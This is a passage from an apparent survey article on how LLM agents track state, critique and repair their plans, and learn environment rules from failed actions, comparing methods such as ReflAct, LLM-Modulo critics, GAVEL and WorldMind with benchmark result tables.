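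This explains how thinking can make an agent worse. GPT-4o solved some ALFWorld tasks without thoughts but failed them with ReAct. In ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, an agent had to boil some lead. It saw a cup of lead on a table, and its next thought was about heating the lead in a furnace in another room. The thought omitted picking up the cup, which everything the agent planned to do next required, and the agent left without it.

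### Reflecting on the state and the goal

The ReAct instruction in these experiments was for the agent to think about its current condition and plan its future actions. Kim and colleagues replaced it with an instruction to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" before acting. They also rewrote the thoughts in the worked example to match, and called the new method ReflAct.

In that example, the agent has to put a spray bottle on the toilet and has just found one. The ReAct thought is "Now I find a spraybottle 2. Next, I need to take it." The ReflAct thought begins "Currently, I am at cabinet 2 and have found a spraybottle 2" and adds that this brings the agent closer to putting the bottle on the toilet. It includes where the agent is and what it has found, which determine what it can do next, but it doesn't name the next action.

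They tested ReflAct on ALFWorld, on 211 ScienceWorld tasks, and on 20 text adventure games from a collection called Jericho. The table shows the share of tasks solved with ReAct and then with ReflAct:

| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% → 93.3% | 55.9% → 57.8% | 20% → 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.0% → 66.4% | 37.0% → 37.0% | 15% → 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.3% → 83.6% | 53.1% → 58.8% | 10% → 20% |
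| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1% → 60.5% | 27.5% → 33.2% | 0% → 10% |

There were two other baselines. Agents that acted without thoughts did worse than ReAct in every case except Jericho with Llama-3.1-8B, where neither solved any games. Agents that wrote one plan at the start and then acted without further thoughts did about as well as ReAct with GPT-4o, but with Llama-3.1-8B they solved only 14.7% of ScienceWorld tasks. Each Jericho game is worth five points, so even the largest gain there is only three games.

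Kim and colleagues then varied what Llama-3.1-8B wrote before each action in ALFWorld:

| Written before each action | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Thought about the next action (ReAct) | 29.1% |
| The state | 28.4% |
| The goal | 20.9% |
| The state and the goal | 29.9% |
| The state, the goal and the next action | 39.6% |
| The state in relation to the goal (ReflAct) | 60.5% |

Stating the facts did not help by itself, which is consistent with the poor results of status reports in 2022. On these figures, most of the benefit came from working out what the state meant for the goal.

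But that conclusion depends heavily on the 60.5% figure, and Jung and Jung (2026) got a much lower one when they wrote their own version of the experiment in *SGG-ReflAct*. Llama-3.1-8B solved 29.9% of ALFWorld tasks with ReAct, almost the same as in the original experiment, but only 35.8% with ReflAct. The gains for the other two models they tested replicated better, with GPT-4o rising from 80.6% to 89.6% and GPT-4o-mini from 45.5% to 62.7%. In ScienceWorld, however, GPT-4o did slightly worse with ReflAct than with ReAct.

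Jung and Jung also found that reflection became less effective as a task went on. With Llama-3.1-8B and ReflAct in ScienceWorld, the environment rejected 14.5% of actions in the first third of an episode and 71.4% in the last third. They suggest that a distant goal gives the agent little guidance about its next step. To address this, they had the model write four sub-goals at the start and compare its state with the current sub-goal. The overall share of rejected actions fell from 43.3% to 29.9%, and success rose from 25.6% to 33.6%. When the model had the list of sub-goals but still compared its state with the overall goal, success rose by only 1.9 percentage points.

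Agents that have fewer actions rejected do not always succeed more often. With GPT-4o, agents that wrote no thoughts had the lowest rejection rate, 20.9%, but also the lowest success rate.

### Keeping an explicit belief

A reflection is only as accurate as the model that writes it, and it usually describes one version of the state as if it were certain. In planning theory, the standard way to represent uncertainty about the state is a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world given everything the agent has seen and done.

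*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate program to track the state of the world. Suppose an ALFWorld agent needs a mug, and the rules of the game allow the mug to be in any of ten places. The program first gives each place a probability of 1/10. If the agent opens a cabinet and finds no mug, the cabinet's probability drops to zero and the others rise to 1/9. If the agent sees the mug, the probability for the mug's location becomes 1. The program also records what the agent is holding, where it is and what it has already searched. The agent can ask where the mug might be without using up a turn.

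One argument for making the agent track the state of the world is that it helps the agent decide when to gather information. For example, a driver who wants to change lanes needs to know that they haven't checked the blind spot. A simulation of the lane change might show a clear road several times in a row and miss the car that is there.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with both ReAct and ReflAct. Access to beliefs generally improved performance, and combining beliefs with a checker that warned of impossible actions improved every agent. The experiments with the two smaller models also included a version that remembered what the agent had seen but gave no probabilities for unseen objects. This version helped in some settings, but the full belief consistently helped more.

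This comparison does not fully separate the value of tracking uncertainty from the value of extra knowledge, because the starting probabilities came from ALFWorld's own rules about where objects can be, which the memory-only agent did not have. In one task, Sonnet 4.6 had to find an egg that was already in the garbage can, heat it, and put it back there. Without the belief program, Sonnet ran out of turns searching shelves, drawers and stove burners, some of which could never have held an egg. With the program, it worked through a list of permitted places and found the egg. Listing those places in the prompt might have helped almost as much.

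In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested whether knowing the probabilities helps by changing ALFWorld so that objects turned up in some places much more often than in others. Agents that knew the probabilities found objects sooner than agents that knew only which places were possible, but both solved about the same number of tasks by the end. Probabilities therefore matter most when searching takes a lot of time or effort.

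These belief programs were written by hand for each game, which would be much harder to do for a real house or the web. If a learned model replaces the program, the agent can again be given a false account of the world's state. When Kim and colleagues replaced ReAct's thoughts with state descriptions from a separately trained model, performance fell.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) also keeps the belief outside the language model, partly because a model may choose different actions when two histories support the same belief but are worded differently. In *Agent-BRACE* (2026), Singh, Khan and colleagues train an agent to write its belief as text, with estimates of how likely each part is. *PABU* (2026) trains a model to replace its growing history with a short written belief, because irrelevant details in a long history often lead to redundant actions.

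### Do newer models still need it?

Reasoning models already write long chains of thought before they answer, so an added instruction to think may be redundant. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) removed ReAct's thought step on 55 ALFWorld tasks. The success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, dropped from 94.5% to 83.6%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 completed two fewer tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking completed three more, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

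Reasoning models can still lose track of the environment's actual state. Zhou and colleagues found that these models sometimes planned several actions at once and predicted the resulting observations, when they should have acted and checked the result. Longer reasoning made this error possible, and telling the model to describe the present state might not prevent it if the model treats its predictions as real observations.

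The most recent test of ReflAct gives mixed results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct*, ran it on DeepSeek-V4-flash as a baseline for their own method, which learns rules from failed actions. They included TextCraft, a game about crafting items, and WebShop, a simulated online store:

| | No thoughts | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 79.9% | 85.1% | 71.6% |
| TextCraft | 61.7% | 66.7% | 78.3% |
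| WebShop | 18% | 12% | 6% |

ReflAct solved 18 fewer ALFWorld tasks than ReAct, in the environment where it had originally done best. Researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, so the prompt may not have suited the model. Even so, a technique that works only with careful tuning for each model is hard to rely on. (The ScienceWorld results are harder to use, because Zhao and colleagues report a success rate of 13.3% for ReflAct in one table and 5.0% in another.)

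An accurate external record is more likely to stay useful. Sonnet 4.6 solved nearly all of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld unaided, and beliefs saved it only a few steps. But beliefs substantially improved its performance in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only the squares in its field of view. Kumar and colleagues conclude that beliefs help when a task is hard for the model. They repeated their experiments three times for the smaller models but not for Sonnet, so its result is less certain. For stronger models, a belief program will probably make much difference only in harder environments.

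### Can state tracking help with user constraints?

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about user constraints, because the tasks give the agent a goal and the user wouldn't object to any way of reaching it. The exception is WebShop, where a typical request is for a nightstand with drawers, a nickel finish and a price below $140. The agent succeeds only if its purchase meets every requirement.

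In 2022, thoughts helped PaLM meet purchase requirements. It met all of them in 40.0% of purchases with ReAct, compared with 30.1% without thoughts. Later models don't show this pattern. When Zhou and colleagues removed the thoughts, three of their four models did better at WebShop, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rose from 70.9% to 87.3%. DeepSeek-V4-flash also did best without thoughts, and worst with ReflAct.

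ReflAct probably won't help much, partly because it compares the state with the goal, which doesn't include constraints unless someone adds them. Suppose the agent with the wrinkled suit reflects that it is holding a steamer full of water, which brings it closer to removing the wrinkles. The reflection is accurate, but the steamer still breaks the user's rule about heat. The prompt could also ask the agent to compare the state with the user's constraints. However, similar reminders in AdaPlanBench produced more valid plans without many more successful ones.

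State tracking looks more promising for a budget. Whether the next purchase fits the budget depends on how much the agent has already spent, and a program can track that total exactly. This would have caught the price that Claude Opus 4.5 copied wrongly in DeepPlanning, but it would not determine which hotel the agent should give up when the money ran out.

A hidden preference is harder to track, because the agent can't learn that the user dislikes heat by searching the house. *Belief Memory* (2026), by Liao, Wang and colleagues, treats a user's preference as a hidden state and each observation as partial evidence of it. Its memory keeps several possible conclusions, with a probability for each. For instance, if the user declines to use the steamer, the reason could be the heat, the noise or the time it takes. An agent that records only "dislikes steamers" might suggest a hot iron next, while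 one that keeps all three possibilities still has heat recorded as a possible reason.

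## Can an agent find and repair the violations in its own plan?

An agent can correct a plan before acting on it if it gets feedback on what is wrong. The model can criticize its own draft, or a separate verifier can test the draft and report violations. A model that overlooked the steamer's heat while planning may overlook it again on rereading, whereas a program that checks the plan against a list of hot tools will catch it if the steamer is listed. The agent's prompt can also include corrections from earlier failures, so that the agent makes fewer mistakes in new plans.

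### Self-criticism

*Self-Refine* (2023) is the simplest version of self-criticism. One model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and revises it, using a separate prompt for each step. It repeats the feedback and revision until it meets a stopping condition. In *Reflexion* (2023), the model critiques its work after an attempt fails. The environment supplies a score or a failure signal, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the software adds that account to the prompt for the next attempt. Over 12 rounds, success in ALFWorld rose 22 percentage points above strong baselines.

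Reflexion gave uneven results in later tests by Ge, Romeo and colleagues (2025), reported in *SAMULE*. On retail tasks in Tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test, three attempts with Reflexion raised the pass rate to 82.6%, from 64.9% with ReAct. On TravelPlanner, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Reflexion's pass rate was only 5.6%, against 4.4% for ReAct. The model's accounts of its failures there were too general to be useful, and acting on them removed only 13% of the errors that Ge and colleagues had identified. Their own method trains a second model to write the advice, using failures sorted by type and compared with a correct plan. It removed 67% of the errors and reached a pass rate of 20.0%.

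Reflexion also needs a second attempt at the task, which a real customer may not allow. When the agent had to reflect during a single Tau-bench conversation, its retail pass rate was 69.8%.

The best-known test of self-criticism is by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers to make 24, and in graph coloring it had to color points so that no two linked points matched. Blocksworld is a planning task about restacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with meaningless names for the actions and facts. GPT-4 answered, judged its own answer in a separate query, and tried again with the full history of attempts and criticisms, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, an exact checking program did the judging:

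| | One answer | Self-criticism | Program reports only "wrong" | Program reports first error | Program picks from 15 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-criticism did so badly at graph coloring because GPT-4 rejected 96% of the correct colorings and accepted 6.5% of the wrong ones. If those rates hold for first drafts, of which 16% were correct, then only about one in nine of the drafts it accepted was right. In Blocksworld it rejected about 15% of correct plans and accepted about 19% of wrong ones, which was good enough for self-criticism to help. (These two rates are approximate, because the error counts behind them do not match the overall accuracy reported beside them.)

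False rejections do more harm when the model then revises the plan. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) describes a chain of errors in which the verifier rejects a valid plan, the repair breaks it, and the verifier accepts the broken version.

The last column of the table shows a control that many studies of repair lack. GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the same question again until the program accepted an answer. This recovered most of the benefit in three of the four tasks, and Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism matters less than earlier work claimed. Blocksworld, the task in the set most like ordinary planning, is a large exception. Telling GPT-4 the first error raised its accuracy from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% it reached with 25 fresh answers.

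GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and self-criticism can work better when the model has more specific things to check. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) has the model test each action's preconditions against the current state, and reports improvements without an external verifier. In AdaPlanBench, GPT-5.4's judgments closely matched people's when it checked plans against an explicit list of constraints. But *ReFlect* (2026) found that two open 70-billion-parameter models accepted 76% to 98% of their own wrong answers to general reasoning problems across nine checking methods. When a check led to a revision, the model reached the right answer only 5% to 16% of the time.

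### External critics

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argues that a model can suggest useful plans even if it judges them poorly, and proposes a loop in which the model drafts plans and external critics test them. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues built and tested this loop in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024). One critic checks the draft's format, and the others each check a constraint, such as whether a flight exists or a meeting clashes with someone's calendar. If a draft fails, a controller prompts the model again with the original request, the rejected draft and the errors the critics found. The loop ends when every critic accepts a plan or after ten rounds.

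If no critic ever accepts an invalid plan, every plan the loop returns is valid. But the loop can only return plans that the model proposes, so if the model never proposes a valid one, the loop returns no plan.

The tests used TravelPlanner, with all the information supplied, and three kinds of task from Natural Plan, a benchmark of trips and schedules. The table shows the share of tasks solved with one direct answer and then with the loop:

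| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Multi-city trips | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| TravelPlanner | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |

The loop produced no accepted plan for about three quarters of the TravelPlanner requests. Getting no plan is better for a traveler than getting an invalid one, but it still does not meet the request.

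The critics were also the benchmarks' own scoring code, so the agent could test up to ten drafts against that code before submitting one. In a real deployment, someone has to write the critics. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write them, and after minor fixes to syntax and function calls they worked as well as the originals. That is encouraging for constraints that people can state exactly, such as a minimum stay. A request like "nothing too touristy" is much harder to turn into code, and if a language model judges it instead, any guarantee depends on that model's judgment.

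The form of the feedback also mattered. Suppose the model picks a studio with a seven-night minimum for a five-day stay. The controller can report the problem, or it can delete the studio from the list of options so the model can't pick it again. Deleting rejected options raised GPT-4o's TravelPlanner score from 21.1% to 36.1%, although GPT-4o-mini gained less than one point. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) found something similar in a text game, where a message that located the invalid command and listed the permitted ones worked much better than a bare error message. Locating the error without listing alternatives was not enough, but it made little difference whether the list came as prose or as a structured record.

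In June 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind DeepPlanning) tested a verifier that returns more detailed reports, in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*. The verifier checks the names and format of the actions, simulates the plan, and then runs a plan recognizer, a program that guesses which goal the actions are heading for. If the guess differs from the real goal, the report includes the mismatch. The model has five rounds to revise its plan. The framework also translates the formal problem into ordinary language before the model starts.

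| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% → 69.5% | 0% → 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8% → 83.5% | 0% → 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% → 100% | 43.3% → 65.5% |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, had almost nothing left to repair in ordinary Blocksworld. In the Mystery version, accurate reports barely helped the two models that solved no problems alone, so a model apparently needs some skill at a task before it can use corrections. The size of the Blocksworld gains is uncertain because a second experiment in the same study started from different baselines, such as 53.3% for GPT-4o. In that experiment, beyond what the translation achieved, the verifier's feedback added 14.5 points for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 and 6 points for DeepSeek-R1.

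The gain from a repair method should be compared with the gain from simply trying again. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), 16% of failed attempts succeeded when rerun from the same point with no advice, and only improvement beyond that is counted as the effect of a repair method.

### Keeping corrections in the prompt

An external critic has to be available whenever the agent works. Kumar and Cohen use one only on practice problems, in a method called Localized In-Context Learning. Their prompt describes a set of small functions, such as one that lists the possible moves from a cell in a maze, but leaves out the code. The model has to write down what each function would return, as if it were running the program, which makes each step of its reasoning easy to check. Training then repeats four steps:

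1. The model solves a practice problem, giving a plan a₁, …, aₙ.
2. A simulator runs the plan from the starting state and stops at the first action that is impossible in its state. This is action i* = min{i : aᵢ ∉ A(sᵢ)}, where A(sᵢ) is the set of actions possible in state sᵢ.
3. An *oracle*, a program that knows the true rules, supplies what the function should have returned in that state.
4. The software adds that input and output to the function's description as a one-step example.

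For example, if the model tries to walk east through a wall from cell (3, 4), the new example lists north and south as the possible moves from that cell. In the grid-based tasks, the method can also add a correction for the first legal move that led away from the shortest path. The prompt stops changing after 60 practice problems.

The method corrects only the first impossible action because that action leaves the state undefined, so the oracle can't compute a correct answer for the steps after it. Fixing the first error may also remove later ones. Kumar and Cohen tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10-by-10 mazes. Correcting the first error made 59% of plans valid, compared with 56% for correcting all errors and 48% for correcting only the last. With 100 test problems, the difference between 59% and 56% is too small to show which is better. Without a drawing of the maze in the prompt, correcting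 all errors did slightly better than correcting only the first (36% against 32%), while correct examples from random states gave only 8%. The evidence is therefore stronger for choosing examples where the model failed than for using only the first failure.

These are the main results for DeepSeek V3, with 100 test problems in each setting. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target, and the "Sokoban layout" is the same kind of floor plan without the box.

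| | Best other method: valid | Same prompt without corrections: valid | With corrections: valid | With corrections: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid | 59% | 40% | 89% | 89% |
| 10×10 maze | 7% | 20% | 40% | 21% |
| Sokoban layout | 25% | 21% | 63% | 49% |
| Full Sokoban | 36% | 19% | 46% | 20% |
| Blocksworld | 51% | 50% | 68% | 66% |

On the 8×8 grid, the best of the other methods was to sample five plans and take the most common one. Showing the model complete solutions took 20,000 characters, compared with about 2,000 for the corrections, and only 21% of the resulting plans were valid. Most of the text in a complete solution covers steps that the model would have got right anyway. Self-Refine, another comparison method, produced valid maze plans 3% of the time, the same rate as instructions alone.

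The method also works without the unusual program format. When Kumar and Cohen wrote the corrections as plain notes and added them to an ordinary prompt, the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's maze plans that were valid rose from 26% to 63%.

In Full Sokoban, fewer than half of the valid plans reached the goal. Pushing the box into a corner is a legal move, but the box can never come out. An example of a legal push doesn't show the model that the puzzle will be impossible to finish three moves later.

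Corrections can help even when some are wrong. On the maze, 57% of Claude Haiku 4.5's plans were valid when the oracle's corrections were all right, and 36% were valid when the researchers corrupted half of the corrections at random. The result was about the same, 35%, when Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, supplied the corrections instead of the oracle, even though the simulator still located the errors for it.

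Stored corrections suit rules that stay the same across tasks, like the preconditions of an action. They are less promising for user constraints, since a correction for one traveler's budget may be wrong for the next. An agent that serves one person for a long time could store that person's dislikes, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Repairing the plan directly

The broken rule often determines the repair. If a plan has a robot pick up a cup from across the room, it is missing a step that moves the robot to the cup, and software can insert that step without calling a language model. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot planner built on this principle. A language model writes the plan, and a program simulates it on a graph of rooms, objects and their relations. The program encodes the preconditions and effects of nine actions, such as grasping, opening and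 switching on.

Suppose a plan has the robot grasp the milk, which is in a closed fridge. The simulation stops at that step, and the program inserts two steps before it, going to the fridge and opening it. It then simulates the plan again from the start. If the fridge is still open at the end, the program adds a step to close it, because GAVEL also requires robots to close what they open. GAVEL sends the violation back to the language model only when no such edit exists. The model has a limited number of attempts, such as five.

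Some edits make a plan worse, so GAVEL keeps the best version found so far. It ranks versions first by whether every action is possible, then by whether they reach the goal, whether they are safe, and how much they cost. It also stops if an edit recreates an earlier version.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on 100 household tasks that need about 12 actions each. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of calls to the language model in brackets:

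| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, no repair | 21.8% (1) | 41.2% (1) |
| Violations go back to the model | 55.4% (3.4) | 76.4% (2.7) |
| Automatic repair only | 67.7% (1) | 76.2% (1) |
| Automatic repair, then the model | 88.8% (1.7) | 91.8% (1.5) |

For the smaller model, automatic repair beat repeated feedback and needed fewer than a third as many calls. Combining the two did much better than either alone, so they also fix different faults. Stronger models needed the repairs too. On 100 instructions that each combined two to five tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 24.6% of the time alone and 99.2% with GAVEL, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 38.6% to 99.4%. The repairs added almost no planning time.

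These figures depend on the program's account of the actions being correct. The simulator that scored the plans follows the same action rules that the repairs rely on. Wang and colleagues confirmed the single-task results in a more detailed simulator, but neither test checked whether a robot's arm could reach the object. Of the 38 instructions in a set of 500 that still failed, 21 failed because the objects in the request were misidentified.

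Inserting a step also works only if some action can satisfy the missing precondition. No extra step will produce the missing iron for the wrinkled suit, or make the steamer acceptable to a user who dislikes heat. Fixing either fault requires a different way to remove the wrinkles, so both would go back to the language model. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes other automatic edits, such as swapping an action's arguments, reordering steps and using a symbolic planner to fill a gap, but these edits also need a formal description of the actions.

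In *PLAN-AND-PATCH* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), a planning model rewrites only the faulty part of a plan. Most language models write from left to right, which makes it awkward to replace a passage in the middle. A *diffusion language model* instead learns to fill in masked words from the text on both sides. When a plan fails, the model carrying it out selects the steps to change and explains why. The planner then masks those steps and fills them in again.

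In the first test, researchers blanked out parts of correct Natural Plan solutions and had models fill the gaps. The diffusion model DreamReasoner-8B filled 53.7% of them correctly, compared with 27.0% for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size. When writing whole plans, DreamReasoner-8B got only 33.0% right, compared with 48.6% for Qwen3-8B. The gaps in this test were easier to repair than real failures because the text around them was known to be correct.

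On real failures in ALFWorld, the diffusion model's advantage disappeared after both models had been trained for the task: it repaired 28.4% of failed plans and the ordinary model repaired 27.7%. These rates relied on a judge that could see a correct plan when choosing which steps to replace. On 175 failures from ALFWorld and the crafting game TextCraft, the repair rate fell by 12 percentage points for the diffusion model and 8.6 for the ordinary one when the agent chose the steps from its own history instead.

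Plan-and-Patch reports an overall rise from 44.0% to 59.9% in ALFWorld with one repair per failure, but the higher figure is probably too high for an agent working alone. The paper says this figure is based on the agent's own choice of steps, but it appears to be based on the 28.4% rate achieved with the judge's help, since 44.0% plus 28.4% of the remaining 56.0% is 59.9%.

### When a local repair breaks the whole plan

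Most of these methods work by local correction, fixing the step that breaks a rule and leaving the others alone. This can break a global constraint. Suppose a user has $500 for a two-night trip, and the agent's draft has a morning flight for $200, hotel A for $160, a museum visit on the first afternoon for $40 and meals for $80. The verifier reports that hotel A has a three-night minimum, and the agent starts making repairs:

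| Change | Total cost | Violation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (the draft) | $480 | Hotel A requires three nights |
| Move to hotel B, at $210 | $530 | Over budget |
| Take an evening flight, at $150 | $480 | The museum closes before the user arrives |
| Visit the museum the next day | $480 | None |

Each change fixes the reported violation, and the first two also create a new one. A verifier that rechecked only the hotel would approve the plan after the first change, even though it is $30 over budget. Rechecking the whole plan catches the overspend, but the agent still has to work out what to give up. It could just as easily have saved money by going back to hotel A, which would have brought back the violation it had just fixed. And if there were no cheaper flight, the only solution might be to visit another city, which would mean replacing the flight, the hotel and the museum together.

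Plans do go over budget in this way in larger tests. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) found that planners working through a trip in order were within budget 98% of the time on the first day but only 42% by the fifth. Overspending in the first two days caused 62% of the budget failures it analyzed. In its own system, a coordinator divides the money between the days in advance, and a program blocks any booking that would break the budget. Together, these cut budget violations from 12.5% to 4.1%. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) also separates the two kinds of constraint, with one component for each part of the trip and another to coordinate them.

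The LLM-Modulo results fit this pattern, even though its critics recheck the entire plan in every round. Of the tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed at first, the loop fixed about 59% in calendar scheduling but only about 22% in TravelPlanner. Moving a meeting means changing only its time, whereas a trip over budget may need several changes at once. TravelPlanner is also harder in other ways, so the budget can't explain the whole difference.

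Repairs can also damage a plan that was already valid. In the June 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues compared two rules for when to stop revising. When the model stopped at the first valid plan, 71.3% of problems ended with a valid plan. When it continued until it found the shortest plan or ran out of rounds, that share fell to 63.2%, although the share of optimal plans rose from 50.7% to 54.7%. AdaPlanBench's agents likewise broke constraints while improving the quality of their plans. Software can avoid this loss by saving the last valid version, as GAVEL does.

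GAVEL's tests provide little evidence about budgets, because its tasks were independent and had no shared spending limit. GAVEL does recheck the combined plan before the robot starts, since a step from one task can interfere with another, and it tries a different order if the check fails. Plan-and-Patch does not solve the problem, and Kumar and colleagues leave it to future work to keep local edits consistent with the overall goal.

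*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office work, recommends matching the size of the repair to the fault. A wrong formula in a spreadsheet needs only a new formula and another check. If a condition has changed, the agent should find the later steps that depend on it and replan those. Before repeating a step, the agent also has to find out what the first attempt did. A hotel booking request that returned an error may still have gone through, so a second attempt could leave the user paying for two rooms.

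## Can an agent learn the world's rules from its own failed actions?

The best repair methods depend on a program that already contains the rules. Someone wrote GAVEL's preconditions and effects, and an oracle supplied the corrections in Kumar and Cohen's prompts. A new app or an unfamiliar house may have no such program, but an agent can still try actions and see what happens.

In most methods of this kind, the agent repeatedly predicts what an action will do, takes the action, compares the prediction with the result, and turns any contradiction into a rule for later. The predictor is called a *world model*, and it can be the language model itself or a separate program.

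Suppose an agent tries to put a cup in a cabinet, but the cup is still in its hand afterwards. The failure shows that the agent missed a precondition, but not which one. The cabinet door may be closed, or the agent may be too far away.

### Rules from wrong predictions

*Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, January 2026) describes WorldMind, a system in which an agent learns rules from its failed actions. Before each action, the language model writes down the state it expects next. After the action, it summarizes the true state and judges whether the summary contradicts the prediction. This check ignores statements of intent, such as "I will check for a pear", and reports a mismatch only when the two descriptions can't both be true, as when the agent predicted it would be holding an apple but its hand is empty. The model then looks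 for the cause of the mismatch and writes a rule.

In one case, the agent tried to put an object in a receptacle while standing far away from it, and the environment rejected the action. The resulting rule was that the agent must walk to a receptacle before putting anything in it.

WorldMind also learns from successes. When the agent completes a task, the model condenses the agent's actions into a general procedure. For example, the procedure for heating something is to find it, carry it to the microwave, heat it and take it to its destination. For each new task, the software retrieves the two stored entries most similar to the goal and adds them to the prompt.

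Ren and colleagues tested WorldMind on two household benchmarks, EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, completed. SimuRA, an earlier method, simulates actions but keeps no memory between tasks.

| | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| SimuRA | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| WorldMind, rules only | 46.4% | 47.6% |
| WorldMind, procedures only | 48.8% | 48.4% |
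| WorldMind, both | 49.2% | 50.8% |

In Ren and colleagues' results, the procedures alone did better than the rules alone, although the researchers credit the rules with the larger improvement in success. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the rules alone lowered success on EB-ALFRED from 44.4% to 42.4%. Most of WorldMind's benefit therefore seems to come from remembering what worked.

WorldMind changed how agents failed. Some stopped breaking the rules but still didn't reach the goal. With GPT-3.5-turbo on EB-Habitat, failures caused by invalid actions fell from 105 to 67, but failures caused by running out of time rose from 4 to 30.

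These experiments are also a weak test of learning unknown rules, because the prompt already describes when each action is possible. In EB-Habitat, the prompt includes the condition that the robot must be close to a receptacle to place an object there. A learned rule about walking to the receptacle first mostly repeats this condition, so it may work as a well-timed reminder.

Stronger models gained less from WorldMind. On EB-ALFRED, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 67.2% to 70.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 75.2% to 76.0%. One advantage of written rules is that another model can use them. GPT-4.1-mini completed 54.2% of EB-Habitat tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo's memory, more than it completed with its own.

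### Counting failures in Minecraft

WorldMind relies on a language model to work out why an action failed. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary software instead. Its agent, XENON, plays Minecraft, where players make items out of other items. For example, an iron nugget requires an iron ingot, which comes from smelting. The agent has to know each item's ingredients and whether mining, crafting or smelting produces it.

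A small language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, guesses the recipes at first, and some of its guesses include items that don't exist. The only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded. A failure could mean that the ingredients were wrong, the action was wrong, or the controller (the program that moves the character) got stuck.

XENON tells these causes apart by counting. For each action *a* and item *v*, it records the number of successes S and failures F, and it rules the action out when

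F(a, v) ≥ S(a, v) + 2.

The language model can choose only from the remaining actions. Once XENON has ruled out all three actions, which takes at least six failed attempts, it treats the ingredients as wrong. It replaces them with the ingredients of similarly named items that the agent has already obtained, and resets the counts so that every action can be tried again. If more than three revisions fail, XENON treats the item as one that may not exist and removes it from other recipes. When the agent does obtain an item, XENON replaces the guess with the ingredients the agent used.

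Lee and colleagues avoided self-correction because the model often repeated its mistakes after learning that it had failed. They compared the two approaches in a text version of Minecraft with a perfect controller, and also changed the game's rules so that the model's existing knowledge was wrong. The table shows the share of 67 items for which the agent had the right ingredients after 3,000 steps:

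| Who corrects the ingredients | Who corrects the actions | Ordinary rules | Ingredients changed | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Software | Language model | 93% | 93% | 12% |
| Language model | Software | 57% | 30% | 57% |
| Nobody | Software | 53% | 13% | 53% |

The language model corrected actions well under the ordinary rules, probably because it had learned many of the right actions in training. When the researchers changed the actions, it could not set aside what it had learned. A larger model might do so more readily, but an agent that needs to learn a new environment's rules can't assume its existing knowledge is right.

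Counting works well here because there are only three actions and the agent can try them as often as it likes. The method also requires that the agent be able to carry out its attempts. In the full game, with an imperfect controller, XENON reached 54% of its goals with learned recipes and 79% with the true ones. With learned recipes it made no redstone items (the game's electrical parts), because the controller could not carry out the search for their ingredients.

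### Showing only confident predictions

A prediction can also help the agent reconsider an action before taking it. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026), describes a system called WorldEvolver in which the agent drafts an action, a world model predicts the result, and the agent then chooses again. The world model bases its prediction on the recorded results of similar past actions and on rules drawn from its earlier mistakes.

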